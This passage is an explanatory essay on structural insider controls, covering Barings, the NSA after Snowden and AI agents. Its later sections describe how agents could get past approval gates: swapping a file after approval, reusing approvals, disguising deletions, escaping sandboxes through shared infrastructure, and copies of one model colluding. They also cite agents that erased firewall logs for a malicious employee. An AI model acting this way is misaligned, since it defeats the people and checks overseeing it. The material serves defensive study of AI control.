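# Structural security controls that work without understanding the insider's actions

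## What makes a control structural

A structural security control limits what a trusted person or program can do, whatever that person or program intends and whether or not anyone understands its actions. Such controls matter most against insiders, which are people or programs that have legitimate access to a system and might misuse it, such as a bank clerk, a network administrator or a contractor with a badge. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. It counts carelessness and accidents as insider threats alongside theft and sabotage.

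That definition covers only people, but software now holds the same kind of access. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending email or running commands. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that an attacker who compromises an agent can use it as an insider, stealing data or disabling defences while the agent appears to work normally. Official guidance on insiders has been slower to cover this risk. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the AI material that CISA added to its insider threat guide in 2026 covers the use of AI to deceive employees but not the risk from AI systems that hold access themselves.

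Suppose a company employs a clerk to pay its bills. The company could require two signatures on every cheque and instruct its bank to refuse any cheque with only one. This is a structural control because it stops the clerk from paying out money alone, whether or not anyone at the company understands what the clerk is doing. Alternatively, the company could let the clerk sign alone and have an auditor review the cheques each month for oddities such as an unfamiliar payee or two payments for one invoice. This is a detection control, which works only if someone or something recognises misbehaviour. A long-serving clerk knows what an ordinary payment looks like and can make a theft look like one.

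Insiders in general are hard to detect because their access is genuine. Rex Booth, head of information security at the software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very difficult to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives an example similar to the clerk's, in which an attacker takes over an AI procurement agent, then alters contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, leaving audit logs that look legitimate.

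Many real controls combine structure with detection. If the second signatory on a payment reads each invoice and judges whether it is genuine, that judgement is a form of detection, and a good forgery will defeat it. The structural part is only the rule that one person cannot pay alone. It therefore takes some care to work out which part of a control provides the protection.

### Six structural controls

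The cases in the following sections draw on six controls:

- Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. A system can enforce this through fixed roles that nobody may combine. It can also enforce it at the moment of use, as in the two-person rule, where any authorised user may begin an operation but a different authorised user must complete it.
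- Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. An email assistant that works for one employee should be able to write to that employee's inbox and no other.
- An append-only log is a record to which users can add entries but from which nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. It does not stop a misdeed. It stops the insider from quietly erasing the evidence, and somebody still has to read it.
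- A compartment is a part of an organisation or system from which information may not flow freely to other parts. An intelligence agency might keep the files on one source in a compartment that the officers running another source cannot open.
- A rate limit is a cap on how much of something, such as money moved or data sent, may pass per unit of time. The daily limit on a cash machine is a familiar one: a thief with the card and the PIN can still steal, but only slowly.
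- A hardware-enforced boundary is a limit that physical circuitry imposes, so that software cannot simply switch it off. Most processors, for example, can refuse to let one program read another's memory.

Each of these has conditions. For instance, according to the federal requirement reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.04*, separation of duties reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so it offers much less protection against two insiders who work together. Under the same requirement, organisations should also ensure that the staff who administer access do not administer the audit records.

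### The trusted base and the reference monitor

The trusted base of a control is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for the control to hold. For the two-signature cheque, it includes the bank staff who check the signatures and anyone who can change the list of authorised signatories, because a clerk who can add a false name to that list can provide both signatures alone.

The best-known account of what a trusted base should look like comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The study explains that the usual defence until then had been a barrier around the machine and its users, all of whom were cleared for everything inside. Sharing the machine with people who lacked full clearance created a new threat, a malicious user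 with legitimate access who could write programs to attack the operating system on which security depended.

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. One can picture its rules as a table in which each row is a user or program, each column is a resource, and each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. If the action is not in the cell, the request fails. The control is structural because the check does not depend on why the program made the request.

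Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that performs these checks. It must be tamper-proof. It must run on every access, because any program that can skip it becomes part of the trusted base. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing it meets the other two requirements.

The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time that ran the GCOS III operating system, met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always run. The operating system could not itself qualify as the reference monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers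 had already broken into it several times.

Anderson also doubted that testing could provide assurance. If skilled testers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown, because the result depends on how good the testers were. (At the time of the study, no such team was known to have failed.) This matters for any control meant to hold against an insider who may be more capable than the testers.

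The three requirements are still in use. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces an entry from the current US catalogue of security controls that repeats them almost word for word. NIST's *general reference monitor concept* extends the idea to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint", which need not be a computer. Anderson also spelled out the limits of a reference monitor. It relies on correct identification of every user, physical protection of the equipment and communications, and working hardware. It also relies on its builders, since a programmer could leave a "trap door", a hidden way around the checks.

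*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, applies this approach to AI agents. It treats the AI model as an untrusted component. The trusted base includes the operating system, the security policy, a reference monitor and the sandbox, which confines a running program to chosen files, network addresses and functions. The security requirements are the same whether a forbidden action results from an attacker's manipulation, an error by the model or a misaligned objective. The paper cautions that the model may attack the trusted base itself, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use. It also notes that enforcing a policy correctly does not show that the policy was the right one.

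### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

Three years after Anderson's study, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principles aimed to make flaws fewer and less serious. Six of them bear directly on insiders. (The other two are open design, which means not relying on secrecy about how a mechanism works, and psychological acceptability, which means making it easy to use correctly.)

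The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. The usual modern form is an allowlist, which lists the only destinations or actions permitted. The argument for this default is that it makes the designer's omissions easier to notice. An allowlist that lacks a needed entry blocks somebody's legitimate work, and that person soon complains, whereas a list of forbidden actions that lacks an entry lets an improper action through, and in normal use nobody may notice.

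Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the user's authority may have changed in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives an AI example of this problem, in which a customer support agent keeps relying on permissions from start-up, and an attacker who has since compromised one of its components uses those permissions to reach account-management functions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes extending the 1975 principle to check each step of an agent's reasoning loop as well as each access.

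Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use does not reveal security flaws, because ordinary users do not try improper routes, so people have to inspect the mechanism line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of memory protection shows how simple a boundary can be. A hardware register holds a starting address and a length. If these are 40,000 and 10,000, the program can use the 10,000 memory locations that begin at 40,000, and a request for location 60,000 fails. To stop the program from changing these numbers, the processor allows the register to be loaded only when a single "privileged" bit is on. A user's program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that also transfers control, in the same step, to a supervisor program at a planned entry point. The supervisor uses the same hardware to protect itself.

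Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one. Once different people or programs hold the keys, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people each give the correct command. Separation of duties applies the same idea to the steps of a task.

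Least privilege was already a principle in 1975, and military "need-to-know" rules are an instance of it. It limits the damage from an accident or misuse, and it shortens the list of programs that investigators must examine afterwards. The principle is harder to apply to AI agents. A conventional program has a fixed job, so its developer can decide in advance what access it needs, but an agent's job depends on what the user asks for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to all of its tools at all times, even those the current task doesn't require.

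Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that users share. Any shared component may carry information between people whom the system is supposed to keep apart, sometimes through a covert channel, a path not designed to carry information. The only complete remedy is what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete isolation, in which no information or control flows between compartments, and few organisations can work that way. Sharing can also undermine a sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents under internal evaluation got around their isolation through shared infrastructure.

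Smith (2012), a security writer who reviewed the principles 37 years later, found that least privilege, separation of privilege, fail-safe defaults and least common mechanism were thriving. Economy of mechanism was not, because companies sell new features and each feature adds complexity. Complete mediation had also weakened, since modern networks split access decisions among firewalls, spam filters and other products, none of which checks every access. These two principles are the closest to Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be small and always run, so many systems in everyday use probably don't meet his standard.

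### Work factor and compromise recording

Saltzer and Schroeder added two principles from physical security which, in their view, applied only imperfectly to computers.

The work factor is the cost of getting around a control, which the designer should compare with the attacker's resources. Their example was a password of four letters. There are 26 choices for each letter, so an attacker who tries every possibility needs at most

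26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 trials.

Somebody typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without a break to try every possibility, so the password might be adequate against them. A computer that makes a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. The strength of the password therefore depends on who is attacking it and with what. With a rate limit of three guesses a day, the full search would take more than 400 years, however fast the attacker's computer is.

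This kind of arithmetic works only when the attacker has to search through possibilities. For many computer mechanisms, a systematic attack may be logically impossible. If the memory register described above refuses the first request for a forbidden address, it will also refuse the millionth. Attackers have to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in how the mechanism was built, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take. Smith reports that the field has since learned to apply work factors to more kinds of attack, although the results are often hard to compare. For example, knowing how much work it takes to guess an encryption key doesn't help much in estimating how much work it takes to find a vulnerable server.

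Compromise recording means making sure that a breach leaves reliable evidence, instead of or in addition to preventing it. A strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet works this way. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, and the next user will see the damage. Knowing about a breach can be valuable in itself, since a general who learns that the enemy has seen a plan can draw up another. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the technique would carry over to computers, where a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and erase the record of the tampering.

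Logging has nonetheless become a standard feature of secure systems, as Smith observes, but the original objection still applies wherever an insider can write to the log. In one Australian Signals Directorate scenario, an organisation gives an AI agent broad write access so it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

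### Three questions for each case

Saltzer and Schroeder warn that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially those "logically impossible to defeat", can lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole". A secure system has to prevent every unauthorised use, and nobody can easily prove that they have thought of every threat. A mechanism may work exactly as its designers claim while the insider goes around it.

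For each of the cases that follow, it is worth asking:

1. What does the control guarantee?
2. What does that guarantee assume?
3. Does the insider's skill bear on that assumption?

In the cheque example, the guarantee is that the bank will not pay on one signature. This assumes that the bank checks, that the clerk cannot alter the list of signatories, and that the colleague decides independently, which is doubtful if both answer to the same manager or rely on the same paperwork. A more skilful clerk still cannot make one signature count as two, but may be much better at forging the colleague's signature or persuading the colleague to sign.

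## Barings Bank and the separation of duties

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, went into administration on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson, the head of its futures subsidiary in Singapore, had lost more than the group's capital on unauthorised trades. He had hidden the losses for over two years, largely because he supervised both the trading and the clerks who recorded it. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated the collapse and set out its findings in *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

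### How Leeson came to hold both jobs

Trading firms normally split their work between two offices. The front office makes the deals. The back office confirms each deal with the other side, records it, and pays or collects the money.

In March 1992 James Bax, Barings' most senior executive in Singapore, warned London that the bank was in danger of "setting up a structure which will subsequently prove to be disastrous" (quoted in Mahmood 1995, *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings*). Leeson started trading in Singapore later that year. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that Leeson had joined as general manager and head trader in 1992 (Hansard 1995), but *Collapse of Barings*, published by Singapore's National Library Board, dates his appointment as general manager to June 1993. On either account, he ran both the front and back offices for at least the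 last 20 months before the collapse.

Leeson's official job carried little risk. The same futures contract on the Nikkei, the main index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. He was supposed to buy in the cheaper market, sell the same amount in the more expensive one, and keep the difference. Whichever way the Nikkei then moved, a gain on one side would offset a loss on the other. In practice he made large one-way bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and he lost money on them almost from the start.

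### What he was able to hide

Leeson kept the unauthorised trades in an account numbered 88888, which dated from July 1992. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the Board's report, describes how he kept it out of sight. He asked a systems consultant to remove the account from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London, and the consultant did so. He then moved profits out of the account, and losses into it, in three steps:

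1. On the exchange floor, Leeson traded between account 88888 and one of the accounts that held his authorised business. Barings was both buyer and seller, which the exchange allowed if the trade took place at the market price.
2. He told the settlement staff to split the trade into several smaller ones in the company's books and to change the prices.
3. The new prices gave the authorised account a profit and account 88888 an equal loss.

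On 26 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 16,276 Nikkei contracts at 18,210, but the books showed an average price of 18,378. Each point on a contract was worth 500 yen, so the false entry of 168 extra points moved about 1.37 billion yen (168 × 500 × 16,276) into the account that Barings' London office was monitoring.

The Board's figures, which *Not Just One Man* reproduces, show how inaccurate the books were. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

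| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 | 208 |
| 1995, to 27 February | 18.6 | −619 | 827 |

Several people handled these records, but the settlement staff took their orders from Leeson, so they could not serve as an independent check on him.

Barings had plenty of clues. On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to Leeson's company about a shortfall of some $116 million in account 88888, and a director of the company, Simon Jones, let Leeson draft the reply. In London, treasury staff noticed that Singapore's daily requests for dollars were usually split exactly in half between clients' positions and the bank's own, which would hardly ever happen with genuine positions. The group treasurer put this down to poor book-keeping. Detection failed because everyone who saw something odd found an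 innocent explanation for it, and Leeson's reported profits made such explanations welcome.

### The 1994 audit and the final loss

Barings' internal auditors had found the weakness the previous summer. Mahmood reports that they judged the individual controls in Singapore satisfactory but saw a significant risk that Leeson could override them, because he could both start transactions and have them recorded as he wished. They called this "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the comparisons of the company's books with its bank statements and with the exchange's records.

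Jones told the auditors that Leeson would stop at once, but Leeson kept all four duties. Senior managers thought there was too little work in Singapore for a full-time treasury and risk manager, and nobody in London checked whether anything had changed. The Independent reported that the same audit linked Barings' profitability to keeping Leeson for as long as possible. Coopers & Lybrand, the outside auditors in Singapore, judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory for 1994.

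The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's capital at the end of 1994 at about £350 million and its hidden losses at just over £200 million, so the bank might have survived if somebody had found the losses then. By 27 February they had reached £827 million, and closing out the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. About a quarter of the gross losses arose on a single day, so even a competent monthly review could have come too late.

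### Authorisation, recording and custody

Separation of duties puts three jobs in different hands: authorising a transaction, recording it, and holding the money or goods. In a futures business it could work as follows:

1. A trader agrees a deal, within limits that somebody else has set.
2. A clerk who does not answer to the trader takes the details of the deal from the exchange and enters them in the books.
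3. A treasurer pays the exchange only what the recorded deals require.
4. Someone with none of these jobs regularly compares the deals, the books and the cash.

A dishonest trader can still make a terrible deal, but he cannot keep it out of the books, because the clerk copies the entry from the exchange. He also cannot get money for a deal that is not in the books.

Giving one person any two of the jobs leaves a gap. Someone who authorises and records deals can hide a loss, as Leeson did. Someone who records transactions and holds the money can take some of it and write it off as a bad debt. Someone who authorises payments and holds the money can pay an accomplice, although the payment will appear in books he does not control.

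Separation of duties stops the trader from writing the record by which others judge him, but somebody still has to read that record and act on it. It also requires each party to do its own part, because a separate custodian who approves every request adds no protection. At Barings, custody of the money was partly separate, since most of the funds for Singapore came from London. But according to Hansard, London advanced the money without independently checking whether the requests were valid.

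### Clark and Wilson's rules

The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson turned this practice into rules for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security at the time dealt mainly with who could read information. Clark and Wilson pointed out that businesses usually care more about who can change it, because fraud and error both corrupt records.

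In Clark and Wilson's model, nobody may edit protected data directly. Users can change it only by running an approved program, called a transformation procedure. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations, each naming a user, a procedure, and the data that the procedure may change for that user, and it refuses everything else. A payroll clerk might be able to run the procedure that applies an approved pay rise, but could not open the salary file and type in a new figure. Anderson's table of users and resources doesn't include procedures. Adding them lets a system control how a user changes a file as well as whether he can.

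Two further rules bring in separation of duties:

- Whoever draws up the list must make sure that it does not allow one user to carry out every step of a sensitive task.
- Before anyone may use a procedure, somebody must certify that it always leaves the data in a valid state, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

The second rule is meant to stop a person from certifying a procedure with a hidden flaw and then exploiting the flaw. The model also requires each procedure to record its actions in an append-only log.

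Clark and Wilson's rules would have blocked both of Leeson's main techniques at Barings. A certified procedure for recording trades would take the price from the exchange and not let the clerk enter a different one. Dropping account 88888 from the daily report meant changing a program, and a manager who used that program could not have approved the change under the rules. The computer can enforce the list, but people must judge whether a procedure deserves certification, so they are part of the trusted base.

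One of Clark and Wilson's remedies for collusion was to choose at random who performs each step, so that two conspirators could not count on handling the same transaction.

### When two approvers fail together

The benefit of a second approver depends on how far the two fail independently. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts a bad request with probability p. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is p × p, or p². If their failures have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the two always fail together, the chance is

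p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both approvers fail by coincidence. The second is the extra chance that comes from whatever they have in common.

With p = 0.01, independent approvers both fail once in 10,000 requests (0.0001). With ρ = 0.5, they both fail about once in 200 (0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00505), roughly fifty times as often. If the first approver makes a mistake, the chance that the second makes it too is just over 50%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Even ρ = 0.01 nearly doubles the rate of joint failure. The proportional increase is larger for more careful approvers. If each fails only once in 1,000 requests, a correlation of 0.5 makes joint failure about 500 times as likely as it would be if they were independent.

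Two cheque signatories who report to the same manager are likely to have correlated failures. Collusion is the extreme case, in which the second approval is certain. The formula also underestimates the risk from a skilled insider, because p is the failure rate on a typical bad request, and an insider who knows both approvers will look for requests that both are likely to get wrong.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects reports of frauds that its members have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $55,000 in frauds by one person and $324,000 in frauds by three or more. This fits the idea that several insiders together can get past controls that would stop one, but it doesn't prove it, because larger frauds may simply need more people, and groups may be more likely to include a senior manager.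 Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, against $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. The sample also excludes undiscovered frauds.

Human conspirators have to recruit each other, which is a serious risk because the colleague they approach may refuse and report them. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees. An AI agent that needs approval from another copy of itself may not face the same risk.

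### An experiment with AI agents

The most detailed test of the idea on AI agents so far is a September 2026 preprint, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026). It assumes that the agent is the adversary or that an attacker has taken control of it, and it divides the agent's work on a computer among four roles. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate rules on it, an executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program that applies 17 fixed rules, so its verdict does not depend on which AI model proposed the action. The agent has no write access to the gate, its rules or the log.

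Jing built 313 test cases. They included legitimate tasks, openly dangerous commands, and cases that tampered with an action after its approval or deliberately broke part of the system. Another 122 tried to disguise a forbidden action, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form or deleting the file through a different programming language. Of these 122, 117 could run on the test machine.

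| Configuration | Disguised attacks that got through | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full system of four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last drop comes from the sandbox rather than from separation of duties. The sandbox is the only difference between the bottom two rows, and it applies whoever approved the action. With the four roles alone, nearly a third of the disguised attacks got through. Jing reports the two configurations separately so that the sandbox's effect is not attributed to the division of roles.

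The controls refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. The gate permitted all six, but the sandbox did not let the agent write where the work had to be done. Matching the permissions of the two more closely might recover some of these tasks.

The defects found in testing are perhaps more instructive than the headline rates. In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action without checking the file that would run. An agent could obtain approval, swap the file, and have the executor run the substitute. In two of seven tests of this kind, the system deleted a decoy file. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact file, which the executor checks again just before running the file. This raised the share of tampering attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version let an agent reuse an approval, until Jing made each one valid only once. Separation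 of duties on a computer must therefore ensure that the action carried out is the one approved and that it happens only once, both of which a paper cheque provides without much thought from its users.

The numbers warrant caution because one independent researcher ran the tests on a single Windows machine, and most of the results for the sandboxed system come from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those (7.6%) took effect. That rate is close to the predicted one, but the five attacks were not the five the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area, because the sandbox blocked such deletions on only one drive. Jing did not test collusion between agents.

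### Whether copies of a model count as separate parties

Collusion matters because companies already assign different steps of a task to different agents, and those agents may be copies of the same model. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can do so "by routing through each other". Two copies have the same training and the same blind spots. Text that manipulates one copy will probably manipulate the other. If the model has a hidden objective, both copies have it, and they may cooperate without communicating. In the formula, ρ could be close to 1.

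Copies of a model don't always behave identically. Jing asked three models to judge 150 of the test cases five times each, on the setting meant to give the least random answers. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. But this disagreement is not much of a safeguard, because an agent that can resubmit a refused request can keep trying until it gets a favourable answer.

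The second key can belong to a different model, a person or a fixed rule instead of another copy.

A different model is the easiest of these to add, but it may be less independent than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to have more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to use one strong model to check another. The 60% figure measures how often two models choose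 the same wrong answer, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong on the same question. The figure therefore can't be used as ρ, but it does suggest that p² is the wrong estimate for a pair of models.

Independent approvers also add little protection when each one is weak. Jing told models from three companies to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then showed them 59 of the disguised attacks. Claude Opus 5 stopped six, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped three and GPT-6 Astra stopped none. Requiring all three to agree would still have let through at least 50 attacks. These counts treat a model's request for confirmation as approval, on the assumption that the agent would confirm its own request. If a person had answered instead, some of those attacks would have failed.

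The second approver is traditionally a person, and the US National Security Agency adopted two-person access for its administrators after Edward Snowden's disclosures. People do not share a model's training, and they can notice when a request makes no sense in context. But if the person relies on a summary written by the agent, the two approvals share a source of error, much as London's view of Singapore depended on Leeson's reports. Tying the approval to the exact file prevents a later swap, but it does not help a person who cannot tell what the file will do. Jing also notes that people can be persuaded. Human approval is therefore partly a detection control, and it weakens as the agent gets better at explaining itself.

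A model cannot argue its way past a fixed rule, and the rule's errors don't depend on the model's training. Threshold keys, which work only when enough holders combine their shares, apply the same idea through mathematics. But a rule covers only what its author could list in advance. Nearly a third of the disguised attacks passed Jing's gate because the same deletion can take many forms, and a gap in a rule can be used repeatedly until somebody closes it. A more capable agent will probably find more such gaps. Rules work better when an action can be expressed in only a few ways, as with a payment that has an amount and a recipient.

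The exchange published its method for calculating how much security a trader had to deposit for a given set of positions. According to *Not Just One Man*, if London had applied that method to the positions Leeson reported, it would have found that he was asking it to send Singapore far more money than those positions required. Under a rule that released only the calculated amount, he would not have received the excess, even if everyone in London still believed he was their best trader.

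## The NSA after Snowden and least privilege for administrators

Least privilege is hardest to apply to system administrators, the people who set up, maintain and repair an organisation's computers. A payroll clerk needs little besides the payroll program, so an administrator can set the clerk's permissions once and the computer will block everything else. But administrators set the permissions themselves. They also create accounts, reset passwords, install software and make backups, and anyone who backs up a file server must be able to copy every file on it.

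In Anderson's terms, an administrator can edit the table of permitted actions that the reference monitor enforces, so the administrator is part of the trusted base. An organisation can reduce this power by giving each administrator access to only some of the machines, or by requiring a second person for the most sensitive work. But access-control systems sometimes break, and anyone who can repair one can usually weaken it too.

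Edward Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the Hawaii site of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He copied a very large number of classified documents and gave some of them to journalists in 2013.

### What access Snowden had

The main congressional account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). According to the Committee, Snowden used his administrator access to search his co-workers' personal drives and obtained colleagues' security credentials "through misleading means". It also accuses him of getting new positions at the NSA by exaggerating his résumé and stealing the answers to an employment test.

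If this account is right, Snowden did not need to defeat the NSA's access controls to do any of it. He could search the drives with his own login, and, as Anderson had pointed out, a computer treats anyone who enters a colleague's valid credentials as that colleague.

Parts of the account are disputed. The Committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, because it did not want to disturb a possible prosecution. Its staff instead spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. Snowden has publicly denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

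The number of documents is also uncertain. The review puts it at more than 1.5 million, while the House Intelligence Committee's accompanying press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), gives 1.5 million as an estimate. Both figures count the documents Snowden took, and he says he has not shared the full set with anyone. The mass downloads began around July 2012 according to the Committee, and in August 2012 according to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.

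### Forty measures and an audit

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net. The changes the agency announced that year included two-person access, fewer administrators, and data tags that let software check who may open each item. emptywheel's *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016), a post on an independent blog, mentions a related rule requiring two people to be present for certain work on raw data. By June 2015 Secure the Net consisted of 40 measures, and the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that month that it had completed 34 of them.

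Congress ordered an independent check. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers seven measures that the auditors considered relevant to the highest risks. All seven concern privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. The auditors visited four sites between January and July 2016. Government Executive (2017) reported that the public did not see a redacted version until June 2017, after a freedom-of-information request.

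| Measure | Carried out? | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model of system administration | Yes | Tiers of access, with a policy that defines each |
| Count of administrators across the agency | Yes | The NSA had sorted administrators into tiers and removed privileged access from users who did not need it |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing keys |
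| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly | Some high-risk users not covered |
| Technology to oversee privileged users | Not effectively | Some privileged activity not covered |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively | Numbers rose after an initial purge |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effectively | Numbers rose after an initial purge |

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had fully or partially implemented four of seven measures, but only two of those four were complete. The auditors chose the seven for their risk, so the result is not a fair estimate of how many of the other 33 were implemented.

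The auditors examined a two-person rule for entering rooms. The rule is a structural control at the door, because one person cannot enter alone. Once two people are inside, equipment in an unlocked rack is protected only if the companion is willing to watch and object. The rule also does little to stop someone from searching colleagues' drives over the network from a desk, which may be how Snowden got the documents.

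Two-stage authentication is probably more relevant to Snowden's case. It typically requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, so a borrowed password alone is not enough. But NSA officials told the auditors that they had no formal process for deciding which administrators should get it first.

The attempt to cut the number of privileged users went worst. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many it had. Officials said they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer possessed. Between July and September 2013 the agency removed privileged access from a group of users and made them apply by email to get it back, with a justification. It then reported the measure complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the number of privileged users rose continually once re-enrolment began. (The published version blacks out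 the actual numbers.)

Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the staff who may use removable media to move data on or off a system. The NSA did not know how many it had, because its manually kept list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 it made all agents reapply. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the number of agents, so officials counted the difference as a reduction and closed the measure in March. The number of approved agents rose over the next 12 months.

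### Why access grows back

The auditors blamed poor planning. The NSA had no strategy for carrying out the measures or checking whether they were complete, and it did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016. The agency replied that it had acted urgently after the leak and that nobody could eliminate insider risk. It called its progress "a good news story". It added that its mission requirements changed daily with world events, and that its systems and the people who ran them had to keep adapting.

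That last point suggests why a better plan might not have been enough. An administrator who may need to repair a different system tomorrow has a good case for access to it today. The person who approves the request can see that refusing it would stop work, while agreeing slightly increases the risk of a leak that will probably never happen. After the repair, nobody has a pressing reason to take the access away.

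The alternative is to grant access for one task at a time. Suppose an agency has 1,000 administrators who each do ten tasks a day, and an approver needs five minutes to consider each task. Approvals would take about 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. Most organisations instead grant permissions by role, so everyone in a role gets whatever anyone in it might need and keeps it between tasks. The NSA's tiers were an improvement on a single class of administrator, but they still granted permissions by role.

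Some companies use a compromise called just-in-time access, in which an administrator requests a privilege and receives it for a limited period. A person or an automated workflow still has to approve each request.

### Computing permissions from the task

An AI agent usually receives its task as text, which a program can read. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this removes the old obstacle, because software can work out the permissions for each task in a fraction of a second. The September 2026 evaluation tests a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

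1. A role ceiling lists the permissions that an agent working for a given department may ever have.
2. A classifier, which is a small language model trained for this one job, reads the task and estimates how likely it is to need each permission. Riskier permissions require more confidence. In the recommended setting the cut-offs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for high, medium and low risk.
3. Fixed rules based on company policy remove one permission from any forbidden pair.

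A trusted service outside the agent then issues only the credentials that remain, before the task begins.

An AI model generated 600 office tasks for an imaginary company with six departments and labelled each task with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission one, two or three points according to its risk. Four permissions were worth three points, eight were worth two and three were worth one, so an agent with all of them held

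4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points.

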